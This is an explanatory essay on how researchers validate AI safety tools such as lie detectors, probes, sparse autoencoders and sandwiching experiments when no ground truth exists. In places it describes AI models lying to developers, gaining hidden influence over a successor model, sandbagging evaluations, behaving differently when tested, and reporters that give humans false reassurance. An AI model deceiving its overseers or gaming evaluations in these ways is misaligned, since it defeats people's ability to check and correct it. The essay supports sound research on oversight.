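# Validating AI safety tools where no ground truth exists

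## Why can some safety tools not be checked directly?

AI safety tools are methods for finding out whether an AI system is dangerous, or for keeping it from doing harm. Some detect lies, some search a system for hidden goals, and some help people judge work that is too hard for them. Before anyone relies on such a tool, somebody has to validate it, which means finding out how often it is right. They usually do this by running the tool on cases with known correct answers, called the ground truth, and counting its mistakes. This works well for a spam filter because a person can read a thousand emails and label each one. But developers want several of the most important safety tools for cases that no person can label. Researchers therefore test these tools on substitute cases where they do know the answers, and use the results to infer how well the tools work on the cases they care about.

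Suppose a company uses a language model to design the training procedure for the model's successor. The design runs to thousands of pages and no engineer can follow it. The company asks the model whether anything in the design would give the model influence over the successor's behaviour. The model answers no, and a lie detector classifies the answer as honest. The engineers cannot verify the detector's result, because they cannot check the design and have no record of what the model believes. If they go ahead and learn the truth from the successor's behaviour, they learn it too late.

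How much this matters depends on what people want from the detector. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) distinguishes a weak hope from a strong one. Under the weak hope, a lie detector is one of many tools in an investigation, and it can be useful even if it only detects something that tends to accompany lying, such as general misbehaviour. Under the strong hope, it supports claims like "this model does not believe it has goal G, with probability at least 95%", and a developer's whole case for releasing a model may rest on such a claim. Justifying a figure like 95% requires knowing the detector's error rate on the very cases that nobody can label.

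### What the tools look at

A language model is a neural network, which is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers until the network produces the outputs its developers want. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, that changes an existing model's behaviour. As a network processes a sentence, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. An experimenter can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on these activations to distinguish, for example, a model's honest statements from its dishonest ones.

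Probes are white-box tools, which means they use the model's internal workings. Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. One black-box lie detector asks the model yes-or-no follow-up questions and classifies the original statement from the probabilities of the two answers. Another uses a second model to read the chain of thought, which is the reasoning many models write out before they answer.

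Safety tools that look inside a model still have to be checked against labelled examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that evaluating a detector requires examples that can confidently be called honest or deceptive. They add that most of the obstacles to getting such examples are the same whether the detector probes the model's internals or questions the model.

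### Three ways for the answer to be missing

Sometimes a safety tool cannot be checked directly because people lack the expertise to determine the right answer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give a deliberately simple example in which an AI system runs a vault, the SmartVault, and protects a diamond by working the vault's machinery in sequences too complicated for the owners to follow. The owners watch through a camera. If the picture shows the diamond on its pedestal, the diamond may be safe, or somebody may have swapped it for a fake or tampered with the camera. The diamond is either there or not, but the owners cannot tell which. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026), who works on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that people could still read and understand what models produced,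 which much of current safety work depends on. Leike compares the work that remains once people can no longer do this to raising a score on a test that one can neither inspect nor fully trust.

In other cases the missing fact is inside the model. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, so a person can know that a statement is false without knowing whether the model lied. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Anyone can verify that the answers are wrong, but it is much harder to tell whether the model is trying to make Alice believe something or only producing a trained response to a name. Smith and colleagues allow that such questions may not have a definite answer for current models. Features, the patterns of activations that correspond to the concepts a network uses, raise a similar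 difficulty, because nobody has a list of an ordinary trained network's true features to compare with a tool's results.

Some safety tools cannot be checked directly because they are meant to detect events that have not happened yet or that nobody can allow to happen. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers cannot safely put a powerful model in a position to cause serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to use proxies such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Cooney and colleagues describe the same problem for lie detectors, since no one has examples of highly capable models with goals their developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that testing before release cannot anticipate every future failure, so some of what a tool should catch has not been identified yet.

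These gaps need different remedies, and the lie detector in the example above has all of them. Better experts might help the owners of the vault but would do little to answer the question about Alice. Waiting provides labels for some future events, though the delay is a drawback, but we may never see evidence that settles a question about a belief.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A question can be hard and still have a ground truth. Bowkis and colleagues, building on earlier work by Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. Even a proof too long for any human to read is crisp if a computer can check each step.

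Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria for judging the result, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Many of these tasks cause no trouble for validation. For example, people label pictures of buses very well, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes something a picture of a bus. People do much worse at deciding what a research paper implies, which is also a fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for those on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Averaging more judgements would reduce random errors, but if judges all err in the same direction, the average is just as wrong and looks more certain.

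In 1880, a panel of experts would probably have labelled the theory of the luminiferous aether correct, since physicists widely believed that light travelled through this medium. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 helped physicists correct the mistake, which did no great damage in the meantime. But a mistaken verdict that a powerful AI model is safe may lead to its release before anyone discovers the error.

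Validating a safety tool involves a judgment that is itself hard to check. Someone has to decide how much an experiment on a weak, deliberately faulty model tells us about a strong model that does not exist yet, and there is no known correct answer to compare that decision against.

### From the test setting to the target setting

Every validation of this type rests on the same argument. For the lie detector it goes:

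1. The detector separates lies from honest statements in the test setting, a substitute situation in which the experimenter knows which statements are lies.
2. The test setting resembles the target setting, the situation the detector is for, in the respects that matter.
3. So the detector separates lies from honest statements in the target setting.

The transfer assumption is the claim that a result in the test setting will also hold in the target setting. Step 2 is the reason for believing it, and the experiment provides evidence only for step 1. The detector has true accuracy $a_{\text{test}}$ in the test setting and $a_{\text{target}}$ in the target setting. With $n$ independent test cases, the uncertainty about $a_{\text{test}}$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but no value of $n$ limits the difference between $a_{\text{test}}$ and $a_{\text{target}}$. *What AI Red-Team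 Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes a similar distinction. An inference from a safety test to real use needs a large enough sample, but also test inputs that represent the inputs in use and robustness that extends beyond the cases tested.

Suppose the SmartVault's owners add a component, the reporter, that answers questions about the vault by drawing on the AI system's internal computation. They train and test it on simple scenes in which people can be sure what happened, including clumsy camera tampering that anyone would notice. This could produce either of two reporters. One, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, puts what the system has computed about the diamond into human terms. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. The two agree on every simple scene because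 the person's conclusion is correct there. When the tampering is too good for people to notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is on its pedestal.

Both reporters get the same score on simple scenes, so the owners cannot use that score to determine which reporter they have. Difficult scenes would help where more simple ones would not, but the owners cannot label them. Christiano and colleagues note that labeling errors make things worse, because when a person mislabels a scene, the human simulator copies the mistake and scores higher than the other reporter.

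The transfer assumption may still be true. Training might usually produce the direct translator, and a detector developed on simple deception might also work on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Smith and colleagues object only that nobody can currently test whether the detector works in that case. A developer needs evidence that it does before taking a major step, such as pausing a release, in response to an alarm.

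Other sciences have faced the same problem for much longer. Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, describes it as inferring from a "model system", which researchers can study, to a "target system", which they want to know about. The two will always differ somehow, and a difference is important if it concerns one of the features that make the causal claim true. If the claim is that a substance is toxic, differences in digestion are important. For a probe that detects lies, the important differences depend on what the probe responds to. If it responds to a trace that lying on instruction leaves in the activations, it will detect lies the model tells for its own purposes only if they leave the same trace.

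Showing that a model system is similar enough to its target runs into what the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. It requires knowledge of the target, and anyone with enough of that knowledge would not need the model system. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, goes through Steel's main example. Aflatoxins, poisons that certain moulds produce, cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find the same effect in mice. An experiment on people would be unethical, so to learn whether people are more like rats or mice, researchers compared the stages by which each species processes the poison. An early stage was similar in all three. At a later stage, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not, so the rat was the better guide. The researchers needed to know only the stages where an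 important difference was likely, not the whole causal chain in humans.

The support for step 2 came from a separate study of metabolism, and feeding aflatoxin to more rats could not have provided it. AI researchers can use the same strategy to the extent that they can trace what happens inside the target model. This is awkward for white-box tools, because the tracing itself requires the same kind of tool that is being validated.

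Reiss thinks this framing encourages researchers to believe they must first establish a claim about a model system and then extend it to the target, and would prefer to drop it altogether. Researchers could instead start with a hypothesis about the target and ask what evidence would support it. This is good advice when some evidence about the target is available. Reiss thinks it is rare for a target to be entirely closed to direct study, but an AI model that nobody has built yet is one of those rare cases.

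It is hard to define a representative sample of conversations with a language model, because what a user types next depends on the model's last reply, the interface and the user's own choices. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that specifying a probability distribution over inputs does not establish that future inputs will follow it. A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently, as people sometimes do when they know they are being observed. AI models can do worse in evaluations than elsewhere, a pattern that researchers call sandbagging. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades studies separately on whether their findings carry over to real use. Because of this problem, its criteria include whether the experimenters tested or controlled for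 a model's awareness of being evaluated.

### Where the known answers come from

A test setting needs an answer key. The main types of test differ in where the experimenter gets it.

| Kind of test | What the experimenter does | Source of the known answer |
|---|---|---|
| Planted-feature benchmark | Builds data or a network with a chosen internal structure, then runs a tool that should find it | Built in: the experimenter put the structure there |
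| Sandwiching | Has people less able than the model supervise it | Held by experts, who score the result |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Trains a stronger model on the labels of a weaker one | Held by the dataset, in correct labels that neither model sees |
| Easy-to-hard test | Trains or tunes on easy problems and scores on harder ones | Held by the dataset, which has answers to the hard problems too |
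| Model organism | Trains a model to have a particular fault, then runs a tool that should find it | Trained in: the experimenter chose the fault |

The term "model organism" comes from biology, where species such as rats and fruit flies stand in for organisms that are harder to study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes an ongoing worry that researchers may not know which aspects of the target a model must include to remain relevant.

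Sandwiching and weak-to-strong supervision simulate cases where the answer is beyond human expertise. Both belong to research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to help people supervise AI systems on work they could not judge unaided. Easy-to-hard tests also simulate such cases, by treating problems with known answers as if nobody could mark them. Planted features and model organisms give researchers a known fact about the inside of a network. A model organism can also stand in for a fault that has not yet arisen by itself, although training a model to make false statements does not establish whether it believes they are false. Another source of answers, proposed by Bowkis and colleagues, is research problems whose solutions appeared only after the model's training data ends. These are open questions for the model, but the people marking its work can look up the solutions.

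## What is shown when a tool finds features that were planted?

Nobody has a list of the true features of an ordinary language model, but an experimenter who plants the features has a complete list and can count how many a tool finds. Researchers have built several benchmarks this way, starting with very small networks.

### Programs, circuits and synthetic activations

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One of their example programs reads a string of letters and computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The compiled network keeps 14 numbers for each letter. Twelve hold the input. One layer sets the thirteenth to 1 if the letter is "x" and to 0 otherwise, and a later layer writes the average of these ones and zeros into the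 fourteenth. Interpretability tools are used to work out how a network computes its outputs, and a tool is wrong if it gives a different account of this network.

But compiled networks look very little like trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and every variable has its own dimensions, whereas trained networks seem to squeeze many features into shared dimensions. A tool could do well on a compiled network just because the network is so tidy. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers for *INTERPBENCH*, each to carry out a known circuit, which is a set of components that together perform a task. All but one of the circuits came from Tracr programs.

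Their training method uses pairs of inputs, A and B. They run the program on A, but replace one of its intermediate variables with the value it would have on B. They then make the same swap in the network, at the component that should hold that variable, and train the network to match the program's output. With this training alone, components outside the circuit could still affect the answer, so Gupta and colleagues also swapped those components and penalised the network whenever its output changed.

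They used 16 of the networks to compare five methods for finding circuits. A method called ACDC clearly beat one called subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), though earlier evaluations on a few tasks had found no significant difference. This is a real advantage of having ground truth. But the networks also had unusually small gradients, the quantities that measure how the output responds to small changes inside the network. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients and ACDC does not, so part of ACDC's lead may come from the way the experimenters planted the circuits. (Another method that uses gradients did about as well as ACDC, so this can't be the whole story.)

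The planted answer can itself be slightly wrong. When Gupta and colleagues set components outside the planted circuit to zero, instead of swapping in values from another input, some outputs changed. They acknowledge that the networks may not implement the circuits perfectly, though many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable check.

If the experimenter plants a pattern only in the training data, the network may learn a shortcut instead, and a tool that correctly reports the shortcut would get a lower score. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the correct label from the features that a model uses. Tracr avoids a mismatch between the two by writing the weights directly, and InterpBench avoids it by training the internal steps as well as the output.

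Each InterpBench network performs a single task and has few features, so Gupta and colleagues did not use them to test sparse autoencoders, the most popular tool for finding features. Researchers who wanted to do that dropped the network altogether and generated activations straight from a list of features. (Others train a behaviour or a decision rule into a full language model, in which case they know something about what the model does but not how it stores its concepts.)

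### What a sparse autoencoder does

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. An activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ numbers is then a sum

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \mathbf{f}_j, \qquad m > n,$$

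where $\mathbf{f}_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is its strength. On any one input, almost all of the $a_j$ are zero.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to undo this sum. Its encoder turns the activation into a long list of numbers $\mathbf{z}$, called latents, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them as well as it can:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

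The function $\sigma$ sets many of the latents to zero. Each column $\mathbf{d}_j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and the hope is that it matches the direction of a true feature. The standard training objective is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_1\right].$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many latents at once. Some designs enforce sparsity differently. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each input, BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Matryoshka autoencoders have nested groups of latents, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own.

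The true features $\mathbf{f}_j$ do not appear in this objective. It rewards only a sparse and accurate reconstruction, and there may be more than one way to get that. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives conditions under which data of this form determine the features, and states that when the conditions fail, isolating the features becomes much harder or even impossible.

### Looking for 3,200 known features

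Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether good reconstruction goes along with finding the true features. They proceeded as follows:

1. Draw 3,200 directions at random in a space of 100 dimensions. These are the true features.
2. For each synthetic activation, switch each feature on with probability $p_i$, so that about 20 are on at a time, and give each active feature a random strength.
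3. Add up the active features, multiplied by their strengths, to get the activation.
4. Train autoencoders with 3,200 latents, and aim for 20 active latents per input. The autoencoders therefore have the right size and the right sparsity, which nobody could arrange for a real model.
5. For each true feature, find the most similar decoder direction:

$$\text{Recovery}(\mathbf{f}_i) = \max_j \frac{\langle \mathbf{f}_i, \mathbf{d}_j\rangle}{\|\mathbf{f}_i\|_2\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|_2}.$$

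The match score is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so a perfect match scores 1. A feature counts as recovered above 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of around 0.1, so a match at 0.8 practically never happens by chance. Explained variance measures reconstruction, and is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation.

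In one version of the experiment, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200. In the other version, some features were far more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models. The same three designs explained about 71% of the variance and recovered 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common.

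Part of the reason is that, under the uneven distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for slightly more than half of all the times a feature is active. An autoencoder can learn those, neglect the rest and still reconstruct fairly well. This cannot explain the version where all features were equally frequent. In that version, the autoencoders must have found other directions that add up to roughly the right point, which is easier when there are 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions.

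The rare features may well be the ones that matter for safety. If a model has a feature for deceiving its developers, that feature probably isn't active on most inputs.

TopK was the exception, recovering 99.9% of the features when they were equally common and 43% when they weren't. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on every input leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK's success with equal frequencies also shows that the other three designs did not fail there for lack of information. It's less clear how many features anyone could have recovered in the uneven version, since the rarest appear in only about three activations per million.

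A latent can also match a planted feature's direction without detecting the feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) used a toy model in which 22 features shared 8 dimensions, and checked whether each matched latent became active when its feature was present. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 matched latents never did, and in a poorly trained one, 17 never did, including some with a cosine of almost exactly 1.

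One cause was that the toy model stored some features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Bal's measure ignored the sign of the cosine, so a latent for one member of a pair also counted as a match for the other, although it could only fire for one of them. The recovery formula above keeps the sign and avoids this problem. But it measures only the decoder, and anyone using a latent as an alarm needs to know when the encoder will activate it.

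### A more realistic set of planted features

In the experiment with 3,200 features, each feature switches on independently. Real concepts are not independent, since a text about a golden retriever is also about a dog. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and added dependencies of this kind. They arranged 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of each parent can be active at a time. They also made some features tend to occur together, and made a few of the features common and most of them rare. They recommend training autoencoders with only 4,096 latents, because they expect a real model to have more features than any autoencoder has latents.

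Each latent was scored as a detector for its best-matching feature using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms. The best autoencoder design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Simple probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the autoencoders failed to extract.

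The benchmark also exposed a fault in Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which pick latents one at a time, subtracting each contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the planted features overlap more, these autoencoders exploited accidental overlaps to reconstruct the activations better, but they recovered the features less accurately. This fault would be hard to detect in a trained language model, where researchers can't vary the overlap or compare the result with a list of the model's features.

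### Replacing learned parts with random ones

On a real model, researchers have to judge autoencoders by indirect measures, of which three are common besides reconstruction. In automated interpretability, a language model describes what activates a latent, and researchers check whether a language model can use that description to predict when the latent is active. Sparse probing tests whether one or a few latents are enough to classify texts by features such as language or sentiment. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

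Korznikov and colleagues asked whether an autoencoder needs to learn good features to score well on these measures. They trained ordinary autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, alongside three versions with restricted training. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions are random and never change. In the frozen-encoder version, the weights that determine what each latent responds to are random and fixed, and only the thresholds and the decoder are trained. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

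A null test measures the score a method gets when the thing it should learn or detect is absent. If a method with random parts scores nearly the same as one with learned parts, a high score is poor evidence of learning. A null test needs no ground truth, so researchers can run it on the real model.

These are results for BatchTopK autoencoders near the middle of the network:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
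|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Yet the soft-frozen version's directions had almost no chance of matching the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that, in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the probability that a given feature lies within reach of any of the 73,728 latents is below $10^{-315}$.

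Their summary, that the baselines match trained autoencoders, is a little too strong. Different baselines come closest on different measures, and none comes close on all of them. Across two designs and three choices of model and layer, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Because each version had only three training runs, a difference that isn't significant may still be real.

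Automated interpretability scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The soft-frozen version trains its encoder freely, so its latents may have learned to respond to real concepts while their decoder directions stayed close to random. The frozen-encoder version is the fairer null test for this measure, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that a high score shows a latent's decoder direction is meaningful, but weaker reason to think that the autoencoders learned nothing.

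Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained ordinary autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had therefore learned no concepts. In many settings, the reconstruction and interpretability scores were similar to those from trained transformers.

Null tests don't always come out this way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments on a network trained to predict chess moves from written records of games. Nobody planted features in the network, but the record determines the board position after each move, and the network needs much of that information to predict legal moves. Researchers reconstructed the board from autoencoder latents with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for an untrained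 network of the same type. The autoencoders had therefore found real information about the board, but they missed some of it, since linear probes trained with labels reached 0.98.

Even here a score could mislead. At an early layer, where probes found little information about the board, the latents still scored 0.52 because many pieces were on their starting squares. When the researchers left those squares out, the score fell to 0.01. They could catch this because they knew the position, but for a general language model there is no equivalent known state to check against.

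### Using planted features to test the measures

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used planted features to test the measures by which autoencoders are judged. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on the SynthSAEBench data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Because the features were known, Chanin could calculate each autoencoder's true quality and check whether the measures in SAEBench, a widely used evaluation suite, ranked the autoencoders correctly. Chanin also built an oracle, an artificial autoencoder whose latents were exactly the first 4,096 planted features, which no trained autoencoder should outscore.

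Sparse probing did reasonably well. With one latent, its rank correlation with the true quality of the directions was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On rarer features, which the autoencoders were too small to hold, the correlation was 0.01, as it should be. With 16 latents, however, it distinguished poorly between autoencoders, because nearly all of them scored above 0.99 on single features even though their true quality varied considerably.

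Two other measures failed:

- Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for instance one trained on data in which every doctor is male. It measures how much of the bias disappears after deleting the latents most associated with the unwanted concept. With 10 latents deleted, the correlation with true quality was a respectable 0.65, but the oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. With 500 deleted, the correlation was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to get worse scores.
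- Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents that matter most to one classifier, and checks whether that classifier suffers more than its neighbours. With 10 latents deleted, its correlation with the quality of the directions was −0.03, and with how accurately the latents fired it was −0.69.

Chanin could not use planted features to test automated interpretability or causal editing. Automated interpretability needs text for a language model to describe, and a planted feature is just a direction with a number. Causal editing needs a real language model whose output can change. The soft-frozen autoencoders did about as well as fully trained ones on both measures, so the null test raises doubts that planted features could not have raised.

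Chanin also estimated how much scores vary when only the random seed changes. For sparse probing with one latent, the scores of two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between the fully trained autoencoder and the frozen decoder in the table above is 0.03, which was not statistically significant over three runs. Sparse probing can therefore rank a varied set of synthetic autoencoders fairly well but still be too imprecise to settle a comparison on a real model.

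One part of the audit was also tested on a real model. Chanin measured autoencoders repeatedly while training them on Gemma-2-2B, and found that with 500 latents deleted, scores on both of the failing measures fell during training. An untrained autoencoder is surely not better than a trained one, so the falling scores confirm the problem found with planted features. Few other results from planted features have been tested separately on a real network.

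### When a failure counts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. Sparse autoencoders assume that activations are sums of a few directions, and the synthetic data fit that assumption exactly. They argue that a design that cannot find the features here is unlikely to work on a real language model. Gupta and colleagues make the same argument about circuits.

The argument depends on real features being at least as hard to recover as planted ones. Korznikov and colleagues think this is a safe assumption because real features are correlated, which should only make recovery harder. They are probably right on the whole, but real features could be easier to recover in some respects. The planted directions are random, while a real network's directions come from training, and its later layers have to be able to read them. Training may well keep important features further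 apart than chance would. An added complication also doesn't always make every part of the task harder. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths of the features vary more, every design matched the directions better but detected the features' presence less accurately.

Whether an autoencoder fails also depends on how the experimenters trained and scored it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka autoencoders were the best of five designs at recovering features. Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on the same benchmark, using the settings from their own experiment and a different formula for recovery, and Matryoshka came last. One such result is not a good enough reason to abandon a design.

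### What a pass assumes

TopK passed the test with equally common features almost perfectly. We can conclude from this that it finds a language model's features only if we assume that language models are built from features like the planted ones. Korznikov and colleagues doubt that the success carries over to language models, because partly random versions of TopK did nearly as well on Gemma as the trained one. But they had already shown that the measures they used on Gemma can't tell whether an autoencoder has found the true features, so the near tie can't show that TopK missed them, and nobody knows how many of Gemma's features it finds.

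The assumption is doubtful for other reasons. Some features in real models seem to be circular and don't correspond to a single direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their data leave out such features, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include. They also don't know how many features to plant, how strongly to correlate them or how much they should overlap. Such choices can greatly affect the results. TopK's score fell from 99.9% to 43% when only the frequencies changed. Shi and colleagues conclude that these tests establish recovery for the chosen way of generating data. Extending the result to a trained network, they say, requires checking unknown facts about that network, so the extrapolator's circle applies here too.

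Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend their benchmark on the grounds that it reproduces several patterns researchers had already seen in real language models. Matryoshka autoencoders do well on measures of feature quality despite reconstructing poorly, and Matching Pursuit does the opposite. Autoencoders perform worse than probes trained with labels. Allowing more active latents catches more cases of a feature but produces more false positives. JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform almost equally well. This much agreement would be surprising if the synthetic features were nothing like real ones.

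The patterns shared by toy and real models are decent evidence, but the same symptom can have different causes. On real models, researchers have found latents that fail to activate when their concept is plainly present, and traced this to hierarchies of features. Bal found the same failure in a toy model with no hierarchy. The evidence from real models is also weaker than it looked, since some of it comes from SAEBench, which includes the two measures that failed Chanin's audit. Most of the shared patterns are weaknesses, so they make it more believable that a design that fails on planted features will fail on a real model for similar reasons. They are much weaker evidence about a design that finds every planted feature, because no one has confirmed that such a design also succeeds on a real model.

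Varying the unknown settings helps to some extent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, the frequencies, the strengths and the depth of the hierarchy, and Matryoshka mostly kept its lead in feature quality while Matching Pursuit kept its lead in reconstruction. But when Chanin varied the synthetic model, the correlation between spurious correlation removal and true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. A ranking that holds under such changes is a better guide to real models than one that doesn't, although all these variations still make each feature a single straight direction.

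## What is shown when non-experts supervise a model and experts mark the result?

Planted features give researchers an answer key for the inside of a network, but they don't help the owners of the SmartVault, who lack expertise. To study that problem, Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed in 2021 having people who know less than the model supervise it and people who know more than the model mark the result.

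### People below the model and people above it

The proposal is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. One of Cotra's examples is medical advice. A language model has absorbed far more medical research than any single doctor, along with plenty of outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. People without medical training try to get consistently good advice out of it. They can question it, retrain it or use other models to help, but they can't consult doctors or the medical literature. When they think they have succeeded, doctors assess the result.

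Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into a procedure:

1. The non-experts work on the model until they are convinced that it does the task reliably.
2. The experts examine its behaviour, and compare it with that of a model they have carefully supervised themselves.
3. The researchers use the result to improve the method, and the non-experts try again.

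A method succeeds if the model supervised by non-experts does as well as one supervised by experts, and if the non-experts had good grounds for confidence before the experts marked the result. In the target setting no experts are available, so the method has to work at the first attempt. Each time researchers adjust the method after seeing the experts' marks, they also build a little expert knowledge into it, so a fair final test needs a subject on which nobody has adjusted it.

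The transfer assumption is that a method that lets novices supervise a model less able than experts will also let experts supervise a model more able than themselves. Cotra argues that if the same tools work in many subjects, and for people at many skill levels, there is no particular reason for them to stop working just as the model overtakes the best human. This argument is reasonable but limited, because every sandwiching experiment uses a subject that people already understand. A novice who asks a model about contract law gets explanations that the model learned from textbooks, which people wrote in order to be understood. The model would have no such textbooks to draw on when explaining something that only it knows.

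The design also assumes that the two groups differ in knowledge but not in what they want. If doctors care more than their patients do about living longer, and less about side effects, the doctors may mark a difference in preferences as a mistake.

### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues simplified the procedure by having participants only chat with the model, not retrain it, and by using correct answers from existing datasets instead of experts. One dataset, MMLU, has multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other, QuALITY, has questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes for each question, so they had to rely on the model to find information in the story.

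Ten people took part, five for each dataset. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57 | 49 |
| Model, asked directly | 57 | 59 |
| Model, best result | 66 | 67 |
| Participants with the model | 75 | 77 |
| Participants with the model, weighted majority vote | 78 | 86 |
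| Published estimate for experts or untimed readers | 90 | 94 |

With the model's help, participants scored higher than they did alone and higher than the model's best result, which came from choosing the best of 20 attempts at reasoning. The experiment's main purpose was to show that researchers could study scalable oversight with existing models, and Bowman and colleagues took the result as encouraging evidence that they could.

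The experiment was a rather weak test of sandwiching because the participants knew nearly as much as the model. On MMLU they were as accurate as the model when it was asked directly, and a majority vote of the participants working alone matched its best result. Bowman and colleagues also left out one participant from each group because these two outperformed the model without help, scoring 84% and 89%. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which no supervisor in the target setting would. They were also overconfident. When the weighted vote gave an answer the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method wasn't good enough for high-stakes use.

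### Answering what you know and accepting the rest

The participants reported cross-examining the model, for instance by asking about each answer choice separately and looking for inconsistencies. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, went back to the transcripts to see whether this explained their higher scores. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. The transcripts of a second experiment, with a stronger model, had the same pattern.

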